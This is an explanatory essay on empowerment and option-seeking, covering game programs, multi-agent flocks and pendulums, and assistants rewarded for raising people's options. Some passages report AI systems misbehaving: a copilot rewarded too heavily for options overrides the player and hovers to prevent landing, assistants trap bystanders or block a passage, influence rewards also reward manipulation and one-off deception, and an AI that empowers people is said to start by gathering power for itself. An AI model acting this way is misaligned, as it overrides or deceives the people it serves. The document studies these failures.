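In many board games, it is an advantage to have greater mobility, meaning more legal moves than the opponent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an Othello program that Hibbard wrote in 1980. It scored each position as a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights from experience. The program improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature for its own number of legal moves minus its opponent's. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it. Its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves left, and those were bad.

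A feature that didn't help the program win would have ended up with a weight of zero. The program therefore sought options because they helped it win, which fits Turner's account of options as a means to other goals.

Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021), in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, tested mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, in 695 games. Each program looked two moves ahead and scored positions by a single rule. Programs that sought more legal moves won 57.75% of the time on average, compared with 62.09% for programs that sought more pieces and 48.52% for programs that gave every position the same score. Seeking more legal moves was the best rule in 65 of the games, while seeking as few as possible was best in 13 others. Keeping options open is therefore a good default for a player who knows nothing about a game, although the opposite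 strategy is sometimes better.

Practical game programs give mobility less weight than winning. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a typical chess evaluation as a weighted sum of material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre, with material dominant. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) evaluates a disc-flipping game by giving a player 5 points for each legal move they have more than their opponent, and about 10,000 points for a win. A lead of 20 moves is therefore worth 100 points, about 1% of a win.

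Another scoring rule comes from *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020). If M₁ and M₂ are the average numbers of moves available to the first and second players during a game, its final score is

M₁/M₂ if the first player wins, and −M₂/M₁ if the second player wins

A draw scores zero. The first player scores 0.5 for winning with an average of 10 available moves to the opponent's 20, and −0.5 for losing with an average of 20 to the opponent's 10. The first player therefore prefers any win to any loss, and mobility only affects how wins rank against other wins and losses against other losses.

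A chess player who maximised only options would turn down a winning sacrifice. Suppose White can give up the queen and force checkmate two moves later, or keep the queen and play on. Checkmate ends the game and leaves White no further moves, while playing on leads to thousands of possible positions. The same player would avoid giving checkmate even when it required no sacrifice.

Subtracting the opponent's moves, as Hibbard did, doesn't entirely solve the problem. Checkmate and stalemate both leave the opponent with no legal moves, but checkmate wins the game, while stalemate, in which the opponent is not in check, only draws it. A player who looks only at the number of moves cannot tell which is better.

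### Did Go programs win by maximising options?

Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote that Go programs had begun to beat people "by maximizing accessible future game states", and Wissner-Gross repeated the claim in his talk. The paper they cite describes a different method. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, explain how a program can choose a move by playing out many partly random games from the current position. It estimates the value of move a as

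W(a) / N(a)

where N(a) is the number of simulated games that begin with the move and W(a) is the total reward from those games. The reward depends only on the result of the finished game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a move that wins 620 of 1,000 simulated games scores 0.62. It beats a move that wins 550, even if the second move leads to many more positions.

The method also adds a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried, so that it doesn't dismiss a good move too early. The bonus doesn't make varied positions valuable in themselves, and one successful version of the Go program MoGo worked best with the bonus set to zero. Gelly and colleagues do recommend steering toward positions with many winning strategies, because real opponents make mistakes, but extra ways to lose add nothing to a position's value.

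The search that Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues built in 2018 comes much closer to Wissner-Gross and Freer's description. They adapted the same kind of tree search to empowerment by replacing the reward with the number of distinct states the agent could reach. To decide which branch c to explore next, their program calculates

states(c) / visits(c) + 0.01 × √( ln visits(root) / visits(c) )

The first part is the number of different end states found per visit, where the Go program would use the number of wins per simulated game. When time runs out, the program that counts end states takes the action with the most reachable states. The two programs could use nearly the same search and still choose different moves because they have different goals.

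The 2018 paper concedes that a "possibly contrived" winning condition could conflict with empowerment, but notes that progress in a game usually gives the player more control. This is true of games in which players collect tools and open up new areas. But checkmate, which is not a contrived winning condition, conflicts with empowerment in every chess game that ends with it.

Some programs prolong games they are already winning. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied an AlphaZero-type program that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program sometimes took longer to win than it needed to. Its training gave it no reason to win quickly, so a certain win in ten moves was as good as a certain win in two. An observer could mistake this behaviour for an attempt to keep the game open.

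### Can a better way of counting options rescue the principle?

Supporters of option-seeking could count outcomes instead of moves, as empowerment already does, but this may make little difference in practice. In Stephenson and colleagues' tests, programs that counted only moves with distinct destinations won 57.59% of the time, almost the same rate as programs that counted every move.

In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel lowers a driver's empowerment even when empowerment is measured over outcomes. Suppose the first driver counts only two outcomes, winning and not winning, where winning means that the other driver alone swerves. With the wheel in place, swerving never wins and going straight wins two times in three, so the channel from the first driver's action to the outcome has a capacity of about 0.47 bits. Once the first driver has thrown out the wheel in full view of the other,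 the first driver is certain to win, and the capacity is zero.

A chess player that maximised its empowerment over only the game's result would have a similar problem. In a winning position, the player can win or deliberately lose, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Giving checkmate fixes the result and reduces that empowerment to zero. The designer has specified which difference matters by grouping outcomes into wins and losses, but the player still has no reason to prefer winning.

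A second defence includes the opponent's response in the channel. Suppose the first driver can either throw out the wheel or lock it into a turn, and the other driver sees which. If the wheel is gone, the other driver swerves. If the first car is bound to turn, the other driver goes straight and gets 4 instead of 3. The first driver's choice therefore determines the other's move, which gives the first driver 1 bit of empowerment over it, compared with zero when both drivers choose at the same time.

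This version is an improvement because it measures the power that Schelling described. But empowerment treats the driver's two possible commitments as equally good, even though the driver gets 4 from one and 2 from the other. The bit also disappears once the driver commits, so an empowerment maximiser would keep the ability to commit without using it, like the fish that valued being able to spawn but never did.

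An agent needs to model how its opponent chooses actions, as well as which actions the opponent can take. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes computer-controlled enemies that try to increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's. They predict outcomes by assuming that the player chooses every action with equal probability. A driver who made this assumption in Chicken would see no benefit in removing the steering wheel, because a random opponent would not respond. To predict the response, the driver has to know that the other driver would rather swerve than crash. It is legitimate to use the other driver's goals in this way, since they are facts about the world that any agent would need to know.

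The third defence, Wissner-Gross's long horizon, can work in Chicken. Suppose each payoff is the number of bits of empowerment a driver will have after the race. A driver who wins can reach 16 outcomes (4 bits), one who swerves alone can reach 4 (2 bits), and one who crashes has no choice left (0 bits). Removing the wheel guarantees the first driver 4 bits. With the wheel, the driver can expect 2.67 bits after the race whichever course they choose, plus at most 1 bit for the choice of course, for a total of at most 3.67. An empowerment maximiser would therefore throw out the wheel, even without being told to win.

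Throwing out the wheel works only because winning brings more options. If the drivers were racing only for pride, each might have 3 bits afterwards unless they crashed. Throwing out the wheel would then leave the first driver with 3 bits. Keeping it would leave more, because the driver could swerve safely and could still choose which way to steer. An empowerment maximiser would therefore keep the wheel, even if a driver who cared about winning would throw it out.

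The same applies to Wissner-Gross's chess example. A long horizon could give a player a reason to win a tournament with a cash prize, but in a friendly game the winner and loser may have the same options the next morning. A chess program with no options outside the game would have no reason to win unless its designer counted a win as a large number of extra options, which would amount to rewarding it for winning.

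## What happens when several agents each maximise their own options?

When several agents share a world, each one's empowerment depends on what the others do. Other agents can block an agent's paths or open new ones, and their unpredictable actions add noise to the channel between that agent's actions and its later observations.

Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. A person alone on the stairs has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If somebody at the other end flips their switch with probability one half, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the first person does, so the first person has no empowerment over it. The first person regains the 1 bit if they can find out beforehand what the other will do.

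### A corridor and a door

Two robots are in separate rooms. Each can reach four places in its own room, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A corridor between the rooms leads to four more places, but only one robot fits inside. The robot that gets in can reach eight places and has 3 bits, while the other still has 2. Their goals conflict because each can gain the third bit only by keeping the other out.

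Each robot's empowerment also depends on what the other might do. Suppose each can enter or wait, and if both enter together, they bump into each other and go back to their rooms. If we count only whether a robot gets in, it has 1 bit of empowerment when the other is certain to wait, 0.32 bits when the other enters half the time, and zero when the other always enters.

If each robot keeps adjusting its mix of entering and waiting to suit the other's, both end up entering about 41% of the time, with 0.40 bits of empowerment each. This is a Nash equilibrium, like the one in Chicken, because neither robot gains by changing its mix alone. Both would do better by taking turns, since each would have 1 bit on its own turns and none on the other's, for an average of 0.5.

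Suppose a heavy door replaces the corridor. It opens only if both robots push, and then stays open. The hall behind it has 12 more places, so once the door is open, each robot can reach 16 places and has 4 bits instead of 2. Their interests coincide, as they did for the discs in the 2013 rope puzzle. But a robot that expects the other to stand still has no reason to push.

### Sharing a small world

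In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv calculated the benefit of coordination in a setting much like the corridor. Two agents on a line of tiles moved simultaneously, and each could step left, step right or stay put. When at least two empty tiles separated them, they could together bring about nine arrangements, or 3.17 bits. When they stood side by side, they could bring about only six. In that case, agents that coordinated their moves could reach log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, while agents that moved independently could reach 2.5 bits.

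The gain from coordinating is small here, and it depends on details of the agents' bodies. When the researchers removed the option of staying put, the pair had 2 bits at every distance and coordination added nothing. In a numerical search through other simple channels, coordination at most doubled the agents' joint capacity. Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents driven by empowerment either to coordinate spontaneously or to move to where they don't interfere with each other. But the calculation covers a single step and assumes the agents already share a signal, so it doesn't show how they would come to share one.

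In an earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked when agents gain from the presence of others. Two agents moved around a small grid and could not overlap. Their empowerment rose as they sensed more of each other's position, but only if they were large enough to collide. An agent that blocks another affects where the other ends up, but this adds to the blocking agent's empowerment only if it can sense the result. The robot in the corridor example could gain in the same way if it could see the other robot, since it would then have some control over whether the other got in, even when it could never get in itself.

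With more agents on the grid, empowerment was highest at a medium density, because agents had little to affect on a nearly empty grid and little room to move on a crowded one. The researchers then let 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid move toward whatever they had found most empowering. Each agent sensed only how many others were within a seven-by-seven square around it. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring. These clusters lasted for a while and then gave way to other patterns. Salge and colleagues explain that such structures give the environment features, so different moves lead to different sensor readings. The agents' empowerment never rose above a few thousandths of a bit, so the gain was tiny in absolute terms.

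### Groups that stay together

Mann and Garnett's restatement of the causal entropic principle predicts that groups will stick together. In the simplest example from *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, eight agents must each choose one of two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but nobody knows which is which. The model treats every final option as equally likely for every agent, so each agent has a four-in-five chance of going through the door with more behind it. Averaged over both possible worlds, the probability that a of the N agents choose the left-hand door is

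P(a) = ½ × (N choose a) × (4ᵃ + 4ᴺ⁻ᵃ) / 5ᴺ

All eight agents choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each tossed a fair coin.

In a more general version, nobody knows how many options lie behind either door. If *a* agents have gone left and *b* have gone right, the next goes left with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). After three have gone left and one right, the fifth goes left with probability 2/3. This fits Weber's law, under which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences, and experiments have found similar rules in insects, fish and people. Following others also helps a group avoid danger. If each of eight agents has a 10% chance of spotting a threat behind one door, and all of them follow any agent that does, they avoid it 78% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent on its own.

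The agreement in this model comes from the observer's ignorance, and no agent has to seek anything. An observer might know that a coin lands on one side four times in five, but not which side. That observer will expect eight tosses to match more often than those of a fair coin, even though no toss affects another. Mann and Garnett see no clear reason why an individual would want more entropy over its future paths, and suggest instead that social rules have evolved that tend to produce it. They also say the model has no clear way to represent groups whose members want different things.

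### Flocks that keep their views varied

In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) describe a model they call future state maximisation, in which each agent chooses its own moves. (Turner here is the physicist Matthew Turner, not Alexander Turner of the power-seeking theorem.) Each agent is a disc moving on an endless plane. At every step it can carry straight on at one of three speeds, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each of which switches on when other discs fill more than half of that sensor's field of view.

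To choose a move, the agent looks four steps ahead. Each of its five possible moves leads to 156 future positions, and the agent works out what it would see from each position, assuming all the other agents fly straight at normal speed. It then takes the move that leads to the largest number of different views. A collision ends a path, so paths that run into other agents contribute fewer views.

Fifty agents following this rule formed a tight flock, although the rule does not require them to stay close or fly in the same direction. Their alignment averaged 0.98 (1 means that every agent has the same heading), which is within 1% of a typical figure for starlings. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control. The flock was less stable when the agents looked fewer than four steps ahead, and it broke into groups when they started too far apart or facing in too many directions.

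The rule favours variety yet produces an orderly flock, because it counts the views an agent could have later rather than the disorder around it now. An agent on its own sees the same blank surroundings wherever it turns, whereas one with close neighbours can change its view a great deal by turning slightly or speeding up. Flying in the same direction as its neighbours keeps them close.

Charlesworth and Turner trained a small neural network on 10 million of the agents' decisions, and it closely reproduced the flock using only an agent's speed and its current and previous views. A real bird could therefore produce this behaviour with a simple reflex, without calculating hundreds of future views. The result does not show that birds evolved such a reflex because it keeps their options open.

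Assuming that everyone else flies straight on works because the flock is so well aligned. Matthew Turner's follow-up, *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, tested agents that allow for some unpredictability in each other's movements. It also replaced the count of views with their entropy, which depends on how evenly the views are spread as well as how many there are. Adding random turns of about five to seven degrees per step to the predicted paths made the flock slightly more orderly, probably because flockmates actually turn by about that much. Much larger prediction errors destroyed the order. Depending on their speed and how sharply they could turn, the agents also formed disordered or rotating groups, which Turner compares to swarms of insects and shoals of fish.

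None of these agents has to give anything up for the others. Neighbours are useful to look at, so staying together suits everyone.

### Other agents as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general treatment, in which agents do get in each other's way. It uses the interference channel from communications engineering. When several people talk by radio on the same frequency, each listener hears one speaker as the signal and the rest as noise. Here, each agent sends a signal through its actions and receives it in its own later state, where the effects of the other agents' actions arrive as noise.

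For small actions, the effects simply add up. What agent n later senses is

Yₙ = Cₙ ( Fₙₙ Aₙ + Σ Fₙₘ Aₘ ) + Zₙ, summed over the other agents m

Fₙₙ describes how agent n's own actions affect its later state, and Fₙₘ describes how agent m's actions affect it. Cₙ is the sensor, which picks out the parts of the state that agent n cares about controlling, and Zₙ is ordinary sensor noise. In the simplest case, with two agents, one channel each and sensor noise of 1, the first agent's empowerment is

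𝔈₁ = ½ log₂ [ 1 + g₁₁P₁ / (1 + g₁₂P₂) ]

P₁ and P₂ are the power available for each agent's actions, and the gains g₁₁ and g₁₂ describe how strongly those actions affect the first agent's sensor. If g₁₁P₁ = 3 and the second agent has no effect, the first agent has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit of empowerment. If g₁₁P₁ stays at 3 but g₁₂P₂ = 2, its empowerment falls to ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

An agent with several channels divides its power among them by water-filling, but its best division depends on how the other agents divide theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore use iterative water-filling, in which each agent in turn works out its best division while treating the others' current choices as fixed noise. The program cycles through the agents until no agent's division changes, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

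Suppose two agents each have 2 units of power and share two channels with a gain of 1, and each agent's actions reach the other at full strength. If one agent puts all its power into the left channel, the other does best to put all of its power into the right one, and each has 0.79 bits of empowerment. But if both start by splitting their power evenly, each finds the two channels equally noisy and has no reason to change, so each has only 0.58 bits. Both results are equilibria, but the even split is worse for both agents. The procedure is guaranteed to reach a single answer only under certain conditions, and the interference in this example is too strong to meet them.

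Once the program has calculated everyone's empowerment, each agent chooses an action. A selfish agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment at the next step. An altruistic agent takes the one that most increases the empowerment of another, specified agent, which is different from increasing its own influence over that agent. Both kinds of agent choose as if the others would do nothing at that moment. Two such robots would probably never open the heavy door, because one robot's push makes no difference if the other stands still.

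### Two pendulums on a tether

The first experiment linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each pendulum was controlled by its own agent through a motor at the hinge. Each agent sensed only its own pendulum's angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. As with a single pendulum, the upright position offered a lot of control, so both agents tried to reach it.

When one motor was much stronger than the other, the stronger pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither selfish agent got upright.

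Neither agent was trying to help the other, although Shah and colleagues call the shared result cooperation. Each pursued its own goal, and the two goals happened to be compatible when neither agent was strong enough to control the other's movement. The word fits better when the researchers made the right-hand agent altruistic. The left-hand pendulum then got upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it would have failed if both agents had been selfish. The more torque the right-hand agent had, the weaker the left-hand motor could be while still getting its pendulum upright.

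### A flock that splits in two

The second experiment used 125 agents moving at constant speed in a space whose edges wrap around. It started from a model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek, in which each agent tends to turn toward the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues added a control that let each agent steer while sensing only its own heading.

Without steering, the flock soon lined up, with its alignment approaching 1, and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. When the agents steered to maximise their own empowerment, they kept much more of it and their alignment stayed near 0. Their headings cancelled out on average because they had formed a band with two streams travelling in opposite directions, not because they had scattered at random.

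This is probably because neighbours that all face the same way pull an agent back whenever it turns, so its steering has little lasting effect. Between two streams of agents moving in opposite directions, the pulls largely cancel, so the agent can turn more freely.

The altruistic flock fits this explanation. In a run with 100 agents, one "leader" maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised the leader's. The 99 lined up with each other, and the leader travelled in the opposite direction. An agent facing the opposite way to its neighbours is a bit like an upright pole, because a slight turn either way will grow. The leader's empowerment increased, while the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

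### Why the two flocks differ

Charlesworth and Turner's agents flew together, but the selfish agents in the 2026 flock did not. The two goals are closely related, so much of the difference comes from what the agents can sense. Agents that look at their neighbours need them nearby to have varied views. Agents that sense only their own heading get no such benefit from neighbours, which mostly interfere with their steering. The 1,000 agents on the grid in 2007 fit the same pattern. They could sense only how crowded their surroundings were, and they gathered into clusters.

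Shah and colleagues also say that the choice of sensor matters, but their model differs from Charlesworth and Turner's in other ways too. Their agents have a built-in tendency to turn toward their neighbours' direction, which Charlesworth and Turner's do not. Their space also wraps around, so an agent can't lose sight of the flock by flying away for ever. Running both flocks with the same rules of motion and swapping only the sensors would show how much the sensors contribute.

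Telling an agent only to keep its options open does not determine whether it will seek out other agents or resist them.

### Does an option-seeker gain by harming a rival?

A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* argued that evolved organisms should spitefully destroy resources that only unrelated rivals can use, as long as they lose little by doing so. The commenter thought a drive to maximise entropy would explain this behaviour better than a drive to maximise power.

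Empowerment can give an agent a reason to harm a rival, depending on how the rival affects it. In the interference example, the first agent had 0.5 bits with an active rival and 1 bit without one, so it would gain half a bit by destroying the rival's fuel. It would lose empowerment by doing the same to a robot whose help it needed to open the door. If the rival's fuel has no effect on the agent, the agent has no reason to burn it. An agent that can see the fuel even has a slight reason to keep it, because burning the fuel removes the choice of whether to burn it.

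Natural selection can favour spite more directly than empowerment can, because it depends on how many descendants an organism leaves compared with its competitors, while empowerment doesn't compare agents. The commenter's point about entropy holds for thermodynamic entropy, since burning a rival's grain releases a lot of heat, but not for the causal path entropy of the 2013 simulations, which covers the futures of the whole system, including the rival's.

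Designers who want a hostile agent can add hostility as a separate goal. The game enemies in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* tried to reduce the player's empowerment and also to influence the player's next state. According to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), the second goal mostly made the enemies stay close to the player.

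Competition can also be useful to a designer. Belikov suggests that rivals could stop an agent from playing with the same switch for ever, by making the switch less predictable or competing for it. This would fail if the rivals were predictable or submissive, or if the agents tacitly divided the toys between them.

### Is a reward for influence a reward for manipulation?

Jaques and colleagues trained agents to seek influence over one another. Each agent's reward combined its ordinary task reward with a score for how much its action a changed the probabilities of another agent's action b:

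c = Σ p(b|a) log₂ [ p(b|a) / p(b) ], summed over the other agent's actions b

Here p(b) is the probability that the other agent would take action b, averaged over other actions the first agent could have taken. Suppose the other agent normally goes left half the time, but goes left 90% of the time after the first agent sends a particular signal. The first agent then scores 0.53 bits for sending it. Averaged over many steps, the score is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so this is a social form of effective empowerment.

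The experiments used two games in which agents collect apples and the group does best if they cooperate. In Cleanup, an agent has to clean a river for apples to grow, and in Harvest, greedy picking uses up a shared supply. Groups with the influence reward collected more in both games than groups without it. In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when going after an apple. Another agent could therefore tell from the influencer's movements that there was an apple outside its own view.

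In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other symbols. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded symbol choice only for influence, not for apples. Agents that were more open to influence from messages also tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations suggest the messages carried useful information, since the listeners learned only from their own apples and could ignore unhelpful messages.

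The influence score counts any change in the listener's behaviour, whether or not it helps the listener. A false fire alarm that empties a building would score as high as a true one, and a driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel to make the other swerve would also score well. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages are safer because listeners will act on a message only if doing so helps them, but add that this may hold only when agents meet repeatedly, so that a liar loses its influence. A stranger who needs to deceive somebody only once has no such reason to be honest, so rewarding influence also rewards manipulation when listeners can't learn whom to trust.

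Two agents can also have high empowerment without saying anything useful to each other. In Belikov's example, they take turns sending each other symbols, and each replies to every symbol in a predictable way. With 1,000 symbols, each agent would have almost 10 bits of empowerment.

### Agents that deceive, bargain and commit

An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than it needs to be. The corridor robots each had 0.40 bits at equilibrium but could have had 0.5, and the agents with two channels could get stuck at 0.58 bits instead of 0.79. Salge and colleagues report that selfish empowerment maximisation sometimes leads to high overall empowerment, but that the outcome depends heavily on the situation. Belikov warns that agents maximising their own empowerment won't necessarily maximise the group's. Altruism toward one agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the others, as in the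 flock with a leader. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines the same danger for people affected by an AI assistant that works for someone else.

The corridor robots could try to reach the better result by agreeing to take turns, but each would have an incentive to cheat. A robot that kept its own turns and also kept the option of entering on the other's would have 1 bit half the time and 0.32 bits the rest, an average of 0.66 bits. If both did this, they would be back at 0.40 bits. To keep to the agreement, they would need to remember who cheated, punish cheating or bind themselves in advance.

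The pendulums and flocks cannot deceive, bargain or make commitments. Charlesworth and Turner's agents expect their neighbours to fly straight on, and the agents in the 2026 experiments treat each other's actions as random noise. A strategic opponent watches what an agent does and responds, so its actions are not random noise. Deception requires agents that can hold false beliefs about each other, bargaining requires offers that depend on the reply, and commitment requires an agent to change what another expects it to do. The equilibrium in the 2026 paper describes how agents spread their power across channels, so it cannot represent a threat or a promise.

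Some of the findings should apply to strategic agents. Unpredictable neighbours will reduce an agent's control whether they are pendulums or companies, and a much stronger agent may hold a weaker one back without ill will. The results are a poorer guide to whether such agents will cooperate. The two pendulums rose together because the tendon and their similar motors made it possible, not because of an agreement that either could break. The agents in the apple games come closest to strategic behaviour, since they learned from each other's actions and could ignore each other's messages. But they met repeatedly, and they sought apples as well as influence.

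## Can an AI be given other people's options as its goal?

A designer can reward an AI for other people's empowerment instead of its own, as in the experiment with the altruistic pendulum agents. Supporters hope such an assistant could help people without knowing what they want. In tests, assistants with this kind of goal have cleared paths, opened doors and helped people land a simulated spacecraft. They have also trapped bystanders and kept agents out of places those agents wanted to enter.

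### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants before it can help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

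The case for this approach rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different goals tend to share many of the same intermediate aims. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, accept that many of these aims are dangerous in a machine. But they point out that an assistant can use the same thesis to decide what to give people, whose goals are often vague or contradictory. Freedom to move, money and good health are useful to almost everyone. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare the assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make decisions instead of choosing the best outcome for them.

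In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself. Their robot would instead protect three quantities: people's empowerment, the influence of people's actions on the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. A broken leg reduces what a person can do, so the robot would try to prevent one without needing a definition of harm. But it would ignore pain that left the person just as able to act, and its designer would still have to decide how to weight the three quantities.

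Cannell goes further and argues that a safe AI needs only to empower us. He concludes that a selfish AI differs from an altruistic one only in whose empowerment it maximises. If that were false, he says, at least one of three other claims would have to be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments, an approximate drive for empowerment is no use to a generally intelligent AI, or such an AI will not learn models of itself and others. He finds all three hard to believe.

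This conclusion is about how similar the two designs are, and it doesn't show that people would like what the altruistic AI did. The swap is also difficult because an AI can record its own actions but has to work out what a person is doing. Myers and colleagues list access to the person's actions as one of their method's main limitations. Cannell concedes that both kinds of AI would begin by gathering power for themselves, so people could not easily tell them apart by what they said or did.

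### Clearing blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. Some assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, choosing either between two candidate squares or among all the squares on the grid. Another maximised the person's empowerment, which it estimated from the number of different states the person and the blocks could end up in. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

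| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

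The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more information about where the goal was. Assistants that maximised empowerment avoided this failure but were slower. When the assistant had a short list that included the right goal, inference was just as reliable and took about half as many steps from the centre.

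In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site. A computer copilot could change their commands. It earned a reward for landing at the site but could not see where the site was. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so the researchers used a substitute. The program simulated ten random flights from the craft's present state and added a bonus for the variance of their end points:

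reward = task reward + c × estimated human empowerment

Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot that had only the task reward. They also said it made parts of the game easier. It mostly steadied and slowed the craft, but players lost some control over the side thrusters.

The copilot still needed the task reward. The weight c was only 0.001, and when the researchers set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, so a copilot rewarded mainly for options could score higher by preventing the landing. Variance also counts noise as control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is the same everywhere, so turbulent air could raise the empowerment score without giving the player more control.

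### Giving another agent more choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to give another agent, the "leader", more choice. They measured choice in three ways: the number of states the leader could reach within n steps, the entropy of its state after n steps, and the entropy of its next action. An assistant can estimate these by watching the leader, whereas calculating empowerment requires a simulator that can try out the leader's possible actions.

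In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader earned 94.3% on a normalised reward scale, and the entropy of its next action was 55.3% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, these figures were 4.0% and 19.1%. An assistant trained only to raise the leader's action entropy helped it collect about as many apples as an assistant trained on the apples themselves. In a game of tag, assistants with this goal protected the leader better than assistants that shared its reward. The researchers suggest this was because changes in how much choice the leader had gave the assistants feedback at every step, while the shared reward gave feedback mainly when someone caught the leader.

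Action entropy is a risky measure of choice, however, because it falls when an agent strongly prefers one option. A leader that goes to each of two equally good apples half the time has 1 bit of action entropy. If one apple is so much better that the leader chooses it 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. An assistant could raise the leader's entropy by making the better apple no better than the other.

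Myers and colleagues instead maximised the person's effective empowerment over a randomly chosen later state. Their method, like EELMA, the program that measured language-model agents, scores later states both with and without information about the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores.

They also proved a link between effective empowerment 𝔈 and the reward J that a person collects on average across many possible goals:

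J ≥ (e/β) × √𝔈

Here e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. With β fixed, quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the minimum reward, but the actual reward could still fall. The proof also assumes a long horizon, a world where every state is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all the possible ways of valuing states. Under the last assumption, being in a cupboard matters as much as being in the kitchen, even though few people want to spend time in a cupboard.

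In the grid with movable blocks, Du and colleagues' method learned faster with only two blocks but did worse than a random assistant with more. Myers and colleagues' method still worked with ten. They then tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, again without real people, using a simulated player that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the player and assistant scored 91.33 with their method, 69.26 with a random assistant and 39.24 with one that tried to infer the player's reward. In the other two kitchens, their assistant beat the random one by about 21% and 40%.

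### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well, then write a large block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers reasoned that programmers have little empowerment while typing routine code, because anyone could predict what they will type. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

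To train the assistant, they took programs written by people and cut them off at random points. A second language model estimated the probability π̂ of the text that came next. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂ π̂(text) < η

With η = 1, the assistant writes the longest continuation with a probability above one half. If the model gives each successive word or symbol a 90% chance, the assistant writes six, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If the next word or symbol has a 10% chance, the assistant stops before it.

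In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In another test, a language model played the programmer. Its success rate on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

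This is a useful result with real people, but the form of assistance is mild because the programmer can reject any suggestion, so the assistant cannot force more options on them. Predictability is also only a rough guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference, and a very predictable line may contain the mistake.

### When protecting options gets in the way

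In two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, the assistant's horizon affected whether it helped. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. Assistants with a long horizon stood on the switch, while those with a short horizon did nothing useful. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. Some assistants with a short horizon stood at the entrance and kept the leader out.

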